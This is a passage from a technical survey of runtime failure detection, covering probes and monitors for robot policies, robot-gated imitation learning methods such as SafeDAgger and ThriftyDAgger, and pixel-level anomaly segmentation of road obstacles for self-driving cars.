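| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four cases. With π0 on the real arm, though, both scored well below the permanent alarm at every published threshold. A permanent alarm gets a high F1 when failures are common, and its score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of these test rollouts failed. It would be useless in practice because the robot could never work, but a probe with an F1 of 0.54 in such conditions still either misses many failures or raises many false alarms.

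A shortage of data may be part of the problem. For π0 on the real arm, the probe had 44 ordinary rollouts to train on, and the altered scenes added only 32. A probe trained in simulation, with its threshold set on altered scenes from the real arm, scored 0.52, while one that used only the smaller set of real data scored 0.48.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also altered the lighting, recoloured the table and rewrote instructions in the passive voice. In most comparisons, adding these changes worked no better than using only the extra objects and simple paraphrases.

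### Failures missing from the training data

The tests on new tasks only partly show whether a predictor can recognise new kinds of failure, because a robot can fail at a new task in a way that was already in the predictor's training data. The robot's model may produce nearly the same activations when the arm freezes while unfolding a cloth as when it freezes while closing a drawer.

In a more direct test from the TaxiNet studies, one test runway had yellow lines that misled TaxiNet, and none of the training runways had such lines. Gupta and colleagues found that their classifier did not predict these failures well, even though it caught at least 90% of unsafe images at every test airport. In many unsafe states, the plane is close to the runway's edge, which looks similar at most airports, so a classifier can catch most unsafe images and still miss failures like these.

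The classifier did learn some subtle causes of failure. By day, TaxiNet sometimes steered towards a marking at the side of the runway as if it were the centre line, and the classifier flagged images with such markings. It also learned that some views are unsafe by day but safe at night, because the runway lights help TaxiNet estimate its position. However, the training data contained examples of both patterns.

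The predictor may also share the policy's blind spots. A probe such as SAFE cannot recover a detail that the policy has discarded, and feature collapse limits novelty scores in the same way. If a policy's activations hardly change when an instruction contains the word "except", the probe has little information from which to predict a failure.

A classifier that receives the camera image directly avoids some of this. TaxiNet blurs and shrinks each image before processing it. The failure classifier receives a more detailed version, but it still has to learn from examples which of the extra details matter.

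### Monitoring without recorded failures

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor that requires only successful rollouts and a written description of the task, with no examples of failure. It runs two checks in parallel, one for erratic motion and one for lack of progress.

STAC checks for erratic motion by comparing each plan with the previous one. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions and carries out the first eight before it plans again. The second half of the old plan then covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. STAC samples many plans each time and measures how far the old and new samples differ over this overlap.

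The difference is small if the old and new plans are both split evenly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, and large if all the old plans go left and all the new ones go right. STAC adds up these differences during the rollout and raises an alarm when the total exceeds that of 95% of successful rollouts.

In one simulated task, two robots closed a box. Changing the box's size reduced the policy's success rate from 91% to 41%. Across familiar and changed boxes combined, STAC detected 99% of failures and let 94% of successful rollouts finish. Three scores based on distance from familiar embeddings raised an alarm in every successful rollout with a changed box.

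STAC misses failures in which the robot moves smoothly but does the wrong thing, such as placing an object in the wrong spot. In tests with mostly this kind of failure, it caught only 44%.

To find the rest, Sentinel uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is failing, based on the video so far, the task description, the time elapsed and the time limit. The two checks together caught 93% of these failures, with a false alarm rate about 7 percentage points higher. The model needs video. When Agia and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single image instead, it labelled every rollout of the box task a failure.

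GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, so Sentinel relies on STAC for urgent failures. In a test with a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and GPT-4o caught nine. Together they caught all ten and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

These policies were small enough to generate many plans at once. With larger policies, Gu and colleagues could give STAC only ten plans per step, and even generating ten took π0 about 1.5 times as long as generating one, and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long. On new household tasks in simulation, STAC had an AUROC of 0.85 with π0-FAST, higher than SAFE's, but 0.48 with π0, slightly worse than guessing.

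## When should a learning robot ask its teacher to take over?

Alarms can also be useful while a policy is still learning. A person who takes over after an alarm prevents a failure and demonstrates what to do in a situation that the policy handles badly. The gate influences what the policy learns because it determines when new demonstrations are given.

In imitation learning, a policy learns to match the recorded actions of a teacher, usually a person. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that such a policy only reproduces behaviour found in the demonstrations, so even a well-trained one cannot guarantee safety.

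No policy copies its teacher perfectly, and small mistakes can build on each other, a problem researchers call compounding errors. Suppose a careful driver always stays within 20 cm of the centre of the lane. If the policy drifts to 40 cm, the camera image is unlike its training images, so its next command is likely to be worse and the car drifts further. More recordings of the same driver may not help much, because they never show how to return from 40 cm. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) found that extra recordings alone did not produce a good driving policy.

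DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), published by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell in 2011, deals with compounding errors by collecting examples from states the policy itself reaches. The policy drives, the teacher supplies the correct action for every state it visits, and the policy retrains on both old and new examples. After several rounds, the training data include the policy's typical mistakes and the teacher's corrections.

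This is a lot of work for the teacher, who must label every state, even on an empty straight road. People also steer badly when the car does not respond to their steering. In a later version, HG-DAgger, the teacher watches and takes control when necessary. The teacher no longer has to label everything, but has to watch all the time. "Robot-gated" methods instead use an automatic gate to call the teacher.

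### SafeDAgger

Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger adds a small classifier to a driving network. From the network's internal activations, the classifier predicts whether the network's steering is close to the teacher's. Write *π(x)* for the policy's steering angle on camera image *x*, and *π\*(x)* for the teacher's. The training label is then

> "safe" if (*π(x)* − *π\*(x)*)² ≤ *τ*, otherwise "unsafe"

Steering angles run from −1 to 1, and *τ* is 0.0025, so the two angles may differ by up to 0.05, or 2.5% of the full range. With this threshold, about a fifth of the initial examples were unsafe. Training proceeds as follows:

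1. The teacher drives, and the policy learns from the recordings.
2. The classifier learns from these recordings and from a second set that the policy has not trained on.
3. The policy drives. Whenever the classifier predicts "unsafe", the teacher steers instead.
4. The states marked "unsafe" join the training data, together with the teacher's actions.
5. The policy and the classifier retrain, and the process repeats from step 3.

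Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. Their teacher was a program with access to the exact positions of the road and the other cars. Before any extra rounds, the policy drove perfectly with the gate on, and the teacher steered 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds, the policy drove perfectly on its own.

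Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly than SafeDAgger, although both trained on the same number of new examples (30,000 in each of the first two rounds and 10,000 in the third). DAgger drew its examples at random from up to 390,000 states per round, while SafeDAgger took its examples only from states the classifier had marked as difficult. Zhang and Cho suggest that this focus on difficult states explains SafeDAgger's faster progress.

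A program can take over within one step of this simulator, a thirtieth of a second, but a person needs longer. In one additional run, the classifier predicted the difference in steering one second ahead, with similar results. Even one second gives a person who has been doing something else very little time to take over.

### Why one threshold causes rapid switching

SafeDAgger uses the same threshold to call the teacher and to return control, so control can switch back and forth. Neural Simplex avoids this with a stricter condition for returning control. In the invented example below, two gates both call the teacher above 0.5, but one returns control below 0.5 and the other only below 0.2.

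| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| One threshold | robot | teacher | robot | teacher | robot | teacher | robot | robot |
| Two thresholds | robot | teacher | teacher | teacher | teacher | teacher | teacher | robot |

With one threshold, control changes hands six times and the teacher acts for three steps. With two, it changes hands twice and the teacher acts for six. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the total burden on the teacher as

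> *B* = *L* · *C* + *D*

where *C* is the number of switches, *D* the number of actions by the teacher and *L* the time each switch costs, measured in actions. If the teacher must interrupt other work and walk over to the robot, *L* might be 5. The burden is then 33 with one threshold and 16 with two. If switching cost nothing, one threshold would be better, at 3 against 6. The two are equal when *L* is 0.75.

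While the teacher is in control, LazyDAgger can compare the teacher's actions with the policy's proposals, so it returns control to the robot based on the measured difference instead of the classifier's prediction. During training, it also adds random noise to the teacher's actions so that the robot encounters more unfamiliar states and records corrections there.

The researchers tested LazyDAgger on three simulated walking and running machines, with trained programs as teachers. Control changed hands 79%, 56% and 46% less often than with SafeDAgger. For the first machine, LazyDAgger reduced the teacher's total burden even if switching took no time. For the other two, it did so only if a switch took longer than 4.3 and 7.6 actions, respectively.

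They also tested it with a person and a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. The counts are totals over ten attempts.

| Gate | Cloths folded | Switches | Teacher's actions | Robot's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 119 |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

According to the paper's appendix, LazyDAgger's two thresholds were equal in this test, which also used no added noise or retraining. The improvement therefore probably came from measuring the difference between the policy's action and the teacher's before returning control. SafeDAgger often returned control too early. LazyDAgger failed twice, both times because the gate did not hand control to the teacher even though the policy's action was far from what the teacher would have done.

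### Asking for help within a budget

Setting LazyDAgger's thresholds requires trial and error, and each trial takes more of the teacher's time. The difference between the robot's action and the teacher's is also an imperfect sign of danger, because a one-centimetre difference is harmless while a gripper moves through open space but can ruin a grasp.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, replace this difference with two scores and call the teacher if either is too high:

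- **Novelty** is how much the actions of five separately trained networks vary. ThriftyDAgger therefore relies on an ensemble and does not have a single-model novelty score.
- **Risk** is one minus the estimated chance that the policy will complete the task from the current state. A separate network learns this estimate, partly from rollouts without a teacher, so the robot has to fail sometimes during training.

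The user chooses a target, such as asking for help at 1% of steps. The program sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of scores in states the policy has visited, and recalculates it after every rollout. The robot regains control only when the policy's action is close to the teacher's and the risk is below its median.

In the main simulation, a robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. Each method trained for 10,000 steps with a human teacher. The table leaves out the initial demonstrations.

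| Method | Interventions in training | Teacher's actions in training | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

ThriftyDAgger called the teacher at just under 1% of steps, but the teacher then stayed in control long enough to perform 42% of all actions. The method's target rate limits only how often interventions begin.

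This also means that ThriftyDAgger's policy learned from more than twice as many new corrections as HG-DAgger's, which may explain part of its higher success rate. But more data alone was not enough, since a version without the novelty score also received more teacher actions than HG-DAgger (2,555) and succeeded in only 49 of 100 attempts. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, the two methods received similar amounts of human help. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, too small a difference to show which is better.

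In the user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and had no time for the game. The figures are averages per participant.

| Method | Interventions | Time spent steering | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
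|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 533 s | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 448 s | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 415 s | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 365 s | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure, but participants still spent 58% of the session steering (365 of about 626 seconds). They found SafeDAgger frustrating because it interrupted them often, sometimes in nearly identical situations. In all the conditions where the robot decided when to ask for help, it waited until someone took over, so the study does not show whether people could respond in time to an emergency.

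### One policy instead of five

Ensembles have a weakness when a task has several good solutions, such as passing an obstacle on either side. The copies may produce different solutions, so their actions vary widely even though the situation is familiar.

*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) was an early method for deciding when the teacher should take over using only a single network. It uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, to produce a range of possible actions. It then compares this range with the teacher's action to assess safety, so the teacher still has to supply an action.

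Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, avoid both problems for diffusion policies, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a plan. During training, a program adds noise to the teacher's actions, and the network learns to work out what was added. Diff-DAgger repeats this exercise while the robot works:

1. The policy generates a plan for the current situation.
2. The program makes 512 copies of the plan and adds different noise to each.
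3. The network makes its usual training prediction for each copy, and its average squared error is the novelty score.
4. If the score exceeds a high percentile of the training scores, usually the 99th, the gate calls the teacher, who finishes the task. In most tasks the score had to be too high twice in a row.

If the training data includes both routes around an obstacle, the network's error should be small on either one, so the choice between them should not raise an alarm.

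Lee and colleagues compared the gates on simulated tasks, using policies that succeeded about half the time. The ensembles had five copies. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate.

| Task | Diff-DAgger | Ensemble disagreement | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88%, 23% | 81%, 69% | 95%, 79% |
| Pushing, one teacher | 83%, 8% | 100%, 89% | 100%, 98% |
| Pushing, two teachers | 100%, 48% | 29%, 10% | 58%, 34% |
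| Plugging in a charger | 68%, 18% | 22%, 73% | 26%, 69% |

The two teachers in the pushing task turned the object in opposite directions, so the ensemble's copies disagreed a lot even on familiar data. This raised the threshold, and the ensemble missed most failures. All three methods used the same percentile, which may not have suited them equally well. With the charger, both ensemble methods fired more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones. In one example, Diff-DAgger called the teacher 9.1 seconds into the attempt, when the charger began to slip. ThriftyDAgger called at 14.7 seconds, after the robot had dropped it, and the ensemble never called.

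Better timing also produced better policies from the same number of demonstrations. Using camera images, Diff-DAgger's policy plugged in the charger in 84% of attempts, compared with 47% for ThriftyDAgger, 37% for the ensemble and 49% for ordinary imitation without a gate. A real robot trained with Diff-DAgger put bread in a toaster in 95% of 20 attempts, compared with 80% for ordinary imitation. Updating the policy took about half an hour, 7.8 times faster than with the ensemble.

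### Corrections during deployment

Newer systems continue this process after a robot has started work. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), a system called Sirius has a person watch the robot constantly and take over when something looks wrong. The policy then retrains on everything recorded so far, weighted so that the person's corrections make up half of the effective training data. The last 15 robot actions before each takeover get zero weight, because the robot was probably already making a mistake during the two seconds or so the operator took to react.

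Sirius learned four tasks, including packing coffee pods and fitting gears onto shafts. The person and the robot together always finished the task. Over three rounds, the policy's own success rate rose and the person spent a smaller share of the time in control. But only one person supervised each task, so the results may depend on that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

A follow-up, *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023), replaced constant watching with an automatic gate. A classifier learns from the moments just before each takeover in earlier rounds, when a person thought the robot was about to fail, so it gets failure labels without the robot having to fail. A second model predicts many possible futures ten steps ahead. The gate alerts a person if these futures are too far from the demonstrations or if the classifier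 predicts a failure. The first round still needs constant human supervision to produce the labels.

With the same number of interventions for both methods, the robot and its human helper packed coffee pods successfully in 92.5% of third-round attempts, compared with 57.5% for ThriftyDAgger. For gear assembly, the rates were 82.9% and 70.0%. In a separate test, a person watched entire rollouts and marked where the robot needed help. Of all the steps marked by the person or the gate, both marked 21% to 32%, depending on the task. The overlap for ThriftyDAgger was 4% to 20%, partly because the values behind its risk score changed as the task progressed, so a fixed threshold caused false alarms early on and missed failures towards the end.

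Researchers now use similar corrections for large robot policies. *DeMaVLA* (2026) trains one policy to fold several types of clothing. A person watches, takes over when folding goes wrong and returns the robot to a state from which it can continue. *DeMaVLA* adds only these corrections to the training data. *AutoIntervene* (2026) automates the decisions about when to call the operator and when to return control, and like LazyDAgger, it uses a different test for each. It calls the operator when the policy's proposed action is unlike the demonstrations of the current phase of the task, but returns control based on a comparison with all the demonstrations.

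### Do fewer requests mean a better policy?

Several of these systems need less human help as training continues. In SafeDAgger's tests, the teacher's share of the driving fell with each round. In *ARMADA* (2025), the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA needed more help than Sirius at the start, so it had more room to improve.

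Fewer requests can mean the policy has improved or the gate has become less sensitive. For SafeDAgger, improvement is the more likely reason, because the permitted difference in steering stayed the same and the policy also drove better with the gate switched off. In Sirius, the person decides when to step in, so interventions might also fall because that person trusts the robot more. But the policy also succeeded more often without help, which suggests that growing trust was not the only cause.

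ThriftyDAgger's request rate is a poor measure of the policy's progress. The program keeps resetting the thresholds to the top 1% of scores, so the gate would still call the teacher at roughly 1% of steps even if the policy became much better.

A third version of Sirius, described in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), makes its gate less sensitive by raising the novelty threshold for tasks that need little human intervention. On the paper's fitted curve, the threshold rises from about the 78th percentile of familiar scores when a person does the whole task to about the 94th when the robot does, so the same familiar scenes would trigger only about a quarter as many alarms. This is reasonable if the robot really has improved.

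The method could also reinforce its own mistakes. After the first round, a person checks the robot only when the gate triggers. If the gate misses a failure, nobody intervenes, and the system may raise the threshold further because it counts the low intervention rate as good performance. To check for this, Liu and colleagues also measure the policy's success rate without human help after each round.

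Another check is to run the old and new policies with the same gate. This is difficult if the gate depends on the policy's internal activations, which change with every retraining. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) instead calls a person based on a separate, general-purpose model's estimates of task progress. Such a gate could stay the same while the policy changes, which would make a drop in requests for help easier to interpret.

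## Can a segmentation network flag obstacles it was never taught?

Most of the scores described so far give one number for a whole camera image. A car that has to avoid a tyre lying in the road also needs to know where the tyre is, so researchers compute a novelty score for every pixel. These scores form a heatmap in which unfamiliar objects should stand out.

The usual starting point is semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns each pixel to a class such as road, car or person. Many of these networks train on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled European street scenes with 19 classes, none of them for lost tyres or unknown objects. For each pixel, the network computes a raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%, so a pixel on a tyre goes to the class with the highest score even though no class fits. *The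 Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger on a street that a leading network labelled "person" with high confidence.

### Three scores from one network

Write *zₖ* for a pixel's logit for class *k*. Its probability is then

> *pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

Three common novelty scores need nothing beyond these numbers:

- maximum softmax probability: *s* = 1 − max *pₖ*
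- maximum logit: *s* = −max *zₖ*
- energy: *s* = −ln Σ exp(*zₖ*)

In this invented example, the network has only three classes: road, pavement and car.

| Pixel | Logits | Softmax score | Maximum logit score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 12, 4, 3 | 0.0005 | −12 | −12.0 |
| Kerb | 8, 8, 0 | 0.50 | −8 | −8.7 |
| Tyre | 4, −4, −5 | 0.0005 | −4 | −4.0 |

The softmax score depends only on the differences between logits, so it is the same for the tyre as for the road, even though the "road" logit is much lower on the tyre. It is highest at the kerb, where two familiar classes have similar logits. The maximum logit and energy scores both rank the tyre highest. Energy includes the logits of both classes at the kerb, so it rates the kerb as slightly more familiar than the maximum logit does. All three scores fail if the network gives the tyre a large logit for some class, and ordinary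 training does not prevent this.

### Staged, pasted and collected obstacles

In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) published the first public dataset devoted to small road hazards. They placed 37 types of object, including a pallet, a football and a toy car, on German streets and recorded 112 video sequences with a stereo camera. People marked the obstacles and the free road in 2,104 frames.

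Blum and colleagues' Fishyscapes relabelled part of this dataset and removed scenes where the hazards were children or bicycles, because Cityscapes already contains those. Fishyscapes also has street scenes with pasted-in animals, furniture and other objects. One set of these objects came from the web and was meant to change every three months so that nobody could tune a method to it.

The pasted objects were much easier to find than the real ones. A score based on how common a pixel's embedding is reached an average precision (AP, where 100% is perfect) of 62.1% on one pasted set but 4.3% on the real obstacles. When the researchers blended the web objects into the scenes more realistically, the same score's AP fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, so some of its earlier success may have come from detecting the pasting. The real obstacles were also smaller.

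On the real obstacles, the softmax score had an AP of 1.8%, barely better than the 0.3% of a random score.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with more varied photographs. One part has 100 web images with unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene. The other has 327 images of obstacles on the road, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, some taken at night or in snow. The labels are secret, so developers must submit their results to a server for scoring.

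### Counting pixels and counting obstacles

A 2,048 by 1,024 image has about two million pixels, so a network with a 1% false alarm rate wrongly marks around 20,000 pixels in every frame. An obstacle 8 pixels wide and 8 high covers 64 pixels. Even if the network marks all 64, only about 0.3% of the marked pixels belong to the obstacle.

AUROC hides this problem because it compares rates that don't depend on how rare obstacle pixels are. The benchmarks therefore rank methods by AP, which averages, over all thresholds, the share of marked pixels that belong to obstacles. They also report FPR95, the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels.

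Both measures count pixels, so one large obstacle nearby can outweigh dozens of distant ones. Chan and colleagues added measures that count whole regions. An obstacle counts as found if the marked regions overlap it well enough, for example by half. The overlap is the area shared by the obstacle and the marked regions that touch it, divided by their combined area. (Any part that correctly covers another obstacle does not count against the method.) A marked region is a false alarm if no more than half of it lies on a real obstacle. The two kinds of error are then combined in the F1 score:

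> F1 = 2 · found / (2 · found + missed + false regions)

The benchmark repeats this for overlaps from 25% to 75% and averages the results.

### Redrawing the scene from its labels

Image resynthesis uses labelling errors to find unfamiliar obstacles. After the segmentation network labels the photograph, a second network draws a new street scene from the labels alone, and a third compares the two pictures. If the first network labelled a tyre as road, the new picture shows plain asphalt there, and the mismatch gives the tyre a high anomaly score. An autoencoder compresses the photograph itself, so it might redraw the tyre well enough to leave little mismatch.

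Road inpainting, a related method, erases patches of road, fills them in from their surroundings and compares the result with the original image. Neither method needs examples of unfamiliar objects, but complex or repetitive textures can cause false alarms.

### Training on borrowed objects

Another approach is to show the network unfamiliar objects during training. Researchers take pictures of everyday objects from a general photo collection such as COCO and often paste them into street scenes. A method called maximised entropy trains the network towards giving every class the same probability on these objects, or about 5% each if there are 19 classes.

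Chan and colleagues compared these methods on their 388 road obstacles. The last two columns require an overlap of half.

| Method | AP | FPR95 | Obstacles missed | False regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 15.7% | 16.6% | 326 | 1,503 |
| Image resynthesis | 37.2% | 4.7% | 334 | 773 |
| Road inpainting | 52.6% | 47.1% | 131 | 586 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.1% | 0.8% | 177 | 158 |

Maximised entropy had a nearly perfect FPR95, but it missed 46% of the obstacles and marked about one false region for every two images. Road inpainting had the worst FPR95 but missed the fewest obstacles. The results are somewhat optimistic because the benchmark set each method's threshold using the correct labels for the test images.

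Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that networks trained on pasted objects can learn to spot unusual textures and then overlook a traffic cone or a bin standing in the lane. Rolland and colleagues' robot monitor handled the similar problem of familiar objects in the wrong places by tracking the objects' positions. Mu and colleagues instead cut objects out of Cityscapes scenes, pasted them onto the road, and removed implausible results by hand. Adding these roughly 6,000 images to the training data raised AP from 92.1% to 94.1% on an older public set of road anomalies. The network still flagged a carriage and some distant mountains by mistake.

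### Regions that no class claims

Mask-based networks drop the rule that every pixel must belong to a class. They propose a set of regions, each with its own class probabilities. Write *m_q(i)* for how strongly region *q* covers pixel *i*, from 0 to 1, and *c_q(k)* for the probability that the region belongs to class *k*. The support for class *k* at that pixel is

> *P(k, i)* = Σ_q *c_q(k)* · *m_q(i)*

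and the novelty score is 1 − max *P(k, i)*. Unlike softmax probabilities, these values can all be low at once. Suppose the road region covers a tyre pixel with a strength of only 0.1, and the network is 98% sure that this region is road. The support for "road" is then 0.098. If no other region covers the pixel, the score is 0.90.

RbA, short for "rejected by all", popularised this idea in 2023. Scoring regions produces fewer scattered specks than scoring each pixel. However, the road region may extend over a small tyre, which then gets a low anomaly score.

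### Results in 2025 and 2026

The table combines Chan and colleagues' early results with later ones listed by Mu and colleagues. *OoDDINO* (2025) adds an object detector to the pixel scores. PixOOD compares small patches of the image with typical patches of each known class and doesn't need training images of unfamiliar objects. All figures are percentages.

| Method | AP, anywhere | FPR95, anywhere | AP, on the road | FPR95, on the road |
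|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| RbA | 90.9 | 11.6 | 91.8 | 0.5 |
| OoDDINO | 85.6 | 7.7 | 94.5 | 0.05 |
| PixOOD | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.3 |
| LARAD | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |

The highest AP for road obstacles in Mu and colleagues' list is 95.3%. Delić, Runtas and colleagues have since reported a new best result with *SAFe* (2026), which is unrelated to the SAFE probe for robot policies. OoDDINO and PixOOD both exceed 93% on the real obstacles in Fishyscapes, compared with 1.8% for the earlier softmax score.

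An FPR95 of 0.07% still means about 550 falsely flagged pixels per frame if the road fills 39% of a two-megapixel image, as it does on average in the obstacle set. That is more than eight times the area of the 64-pixel obstacle. Chan and colleagues warn against treating their benchmark as a safety guarantee, because it covers only a small fraction of the objects that can end up on a road.

These results for road obstacles also leave out everything beside the road. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) scored the whole frame of the Lost and Found images instead of the road alone, and AP fell from 87.46% to 0.20% while FPR95 rose from 1.81% to 70.49%. Buildings, plants and sky produced huge numbers of false alarms. The drop may be somewhat exaggerated. Blum and colleagues point out that the original labels cover only the obstacles and the road, so a truly unfamiliar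 object on the pavement would count as a false alarm. Even so, a car must work out where the road is before it can use such a heatmap.

### Eight pixels at 75 metres

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 900/12 = 75 m to stop. The width of an object in the image is the camera's focal length in pixels, times the object's real width, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object 0.3 m wide at 75 m spans

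> 2,000 · 0.3 / 75 = 8 pixels

The car therefore has to recognise the object when it is 8 pixels wide or earlier, because every tenth of a second of delay adds 3 m to the stopping distance.

Networks that divide the image into patches have difficulty detecting small obstacles. De Martino and colleagues made PixOOD about 18 times faster and reached 75 frames a second on a computer small enough for a car, but with images reduced to 640 pixels across. At that size, an object that spanned 8 pixels in the 2,048-pixel original spans 2.5. The network's patches are 14 or 16 pixels wide, so most of the patch around the object shows ordinary road. In their tests on railway scenes with artificial obstacles, the best average precision fell from 57% at 1,792 pixels to 40% at 640.

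Driving more slowly shortens the stopping distance, so the car can still stop in time if it detects an object only when the object is closer and looks larger. At 20 m/s, the car can stop in 33 m, and at that distance the same object is 18 pixels wide.

### From a heatmap to a list of objects

A planner cannot brake for a cloud of pixels. It needs a list of objects with positions. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, describe a complete sequence of steps for producing one:

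1. SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, finds the road from a few points near the bottom of the image. The novelty score of a pixel is one minus the model's confidence that it belongs to the road.
2. The program marks pixels with scores above 0.5, keeps those within the road area and groups neighbouring ones into regions.
3. It removes large regions at the bottom edge, which are usually the car's own bonnet.
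4. It removes regions smaller than 200 pixels.
5. A second model estimates depth from the same image. The program removes regions that lie level with the road around them, such as manhole covers and painted markings.
6. It matches the remaining regions from frame to frame and accepts a new object only after it has appeared several times in a row.

The researchers measured the average F1 score after each filter, on videos of street obstacles called SOS and on Lost and Found.

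| Steps completed | SOS | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|
| Marking and grouping | 2.9% | 48.9% |
| Removing the bonnet | 2.9% | 49.1% |
| Removing small regions | 23.0% | 48.9% |
| Checking depth | 33.7% | 49.6% |

Removing small regions helped most on SOS, but it would also delete the 8-by-8-pixel object. With the same camera, a square object 0.3 m across covers 200 pixels only when it is within about 42 m. A car travelling at 30 m/s that began full braking at that distance would still hit the object at about 20 m/s (71 km/h). Chan and colleagues' road benchmark uses a lower limit of 50 pixels, which the 8-by-8-pixel object just exceeds.

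The other steps can lose obstacles too. If an object is very close to the car, one of the points used to mark the road for SAM 2 may land on it. The depth check can discard flat debris and spills. Varghese and colleagues consider these less dangerous than objects that stick up, though a patch of oil may matter to a car that has to brake.

*SAFe* instead uses SAM 3, a later version of the same model, to divide the image into segments, and averages the novelty score over each one. It then has SAM 3 find road, pavement, terrain, plants and sky by name, and gives those areas the lowest score in the image. This removes false alarms from things such as a drawing on the road, but it would also hide a tyre that SAM 3 mistook for part of the road.

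### Following an object over several frames

A false alarm caused by a reflection may vanish in the next frame, while a real obstacle should stay in view and look larger as the car approaches. Waiting for three more frames is a small delay in exchange for fewer false alarms. At 25 frames a second, it takes 0.12 s, in which a car moving at 30 m/s travels 3.6 m.

Small regions are hard to match between frames. Varghese and colleagues compare the outlines in successive frames and match those that overlap. If the car's nose dips by a quarter of a degree on a bump, everything ahead moves by about 9 pixels in the image, so the old and new outlines of an 8-pixel object no longer overlap. Engineers can correct for this shift with motion sensors.

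Their tracker, which they call a simple baseline, scored slightly below zero on both video sets. A perfect score is 1, and a negative score means the tracker made more errors than there were objects to track. The best competing method scored 0.44 and 0.37, but it also uses later frames, which a moving car does not have.

### Checking with a second sensor

Something that looks strange is more likely to be a real obstacle if it also rises above the road. In *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars*, Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues (2016) combined a segmentation network with a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views. Unlike the networks behind the novelty scores above, theirs had a class for unexpected obstacles and was trained on examples from Lost and Found. The test images included nine objects absent from the training set.

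| Alarm requires | Obstacles detected | Frames with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.8% | 5.3% |
| Stereo | 55.4% | 28.0% |
| Both | 42.1% | 0.3% |
| Either | 84.1% | 30.4% |
| Weighted combination | 82.8% | 24.4% |

Römer and colleagues found the same tradeoff when they combined two signals in a robot. Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than half of the obstacles. The weighted combination, which multiplies the probabilities from the checks, detected over 90% of obstacles up to 50 m away. A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² can stop within 50 m if it is traveling below about 24 m/s (88 km/h), not counting any delay.

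The test scenes were deliberately difficult, with drawings on the road and uneven surfaces. In ordinary driving, the weighted combination raised one false alarm every 2 km, or about one a minute at 30 m/s, which is far too many for emergency braking. A car could ease off the accelerator for a doubtful object and brake hard only when both sensors detect it, but then it couldn't brake hard until it was close enough for the stereo camera to confirm the object.

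Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, which avoids the guesswork of estimating depth from images. However, an object 0.3 m wide at 75 m spans only 0.23 degrees, so a lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart would hit it once or twice in each row. Radar works in darkness and fog, but its resolution is usually even coarser.

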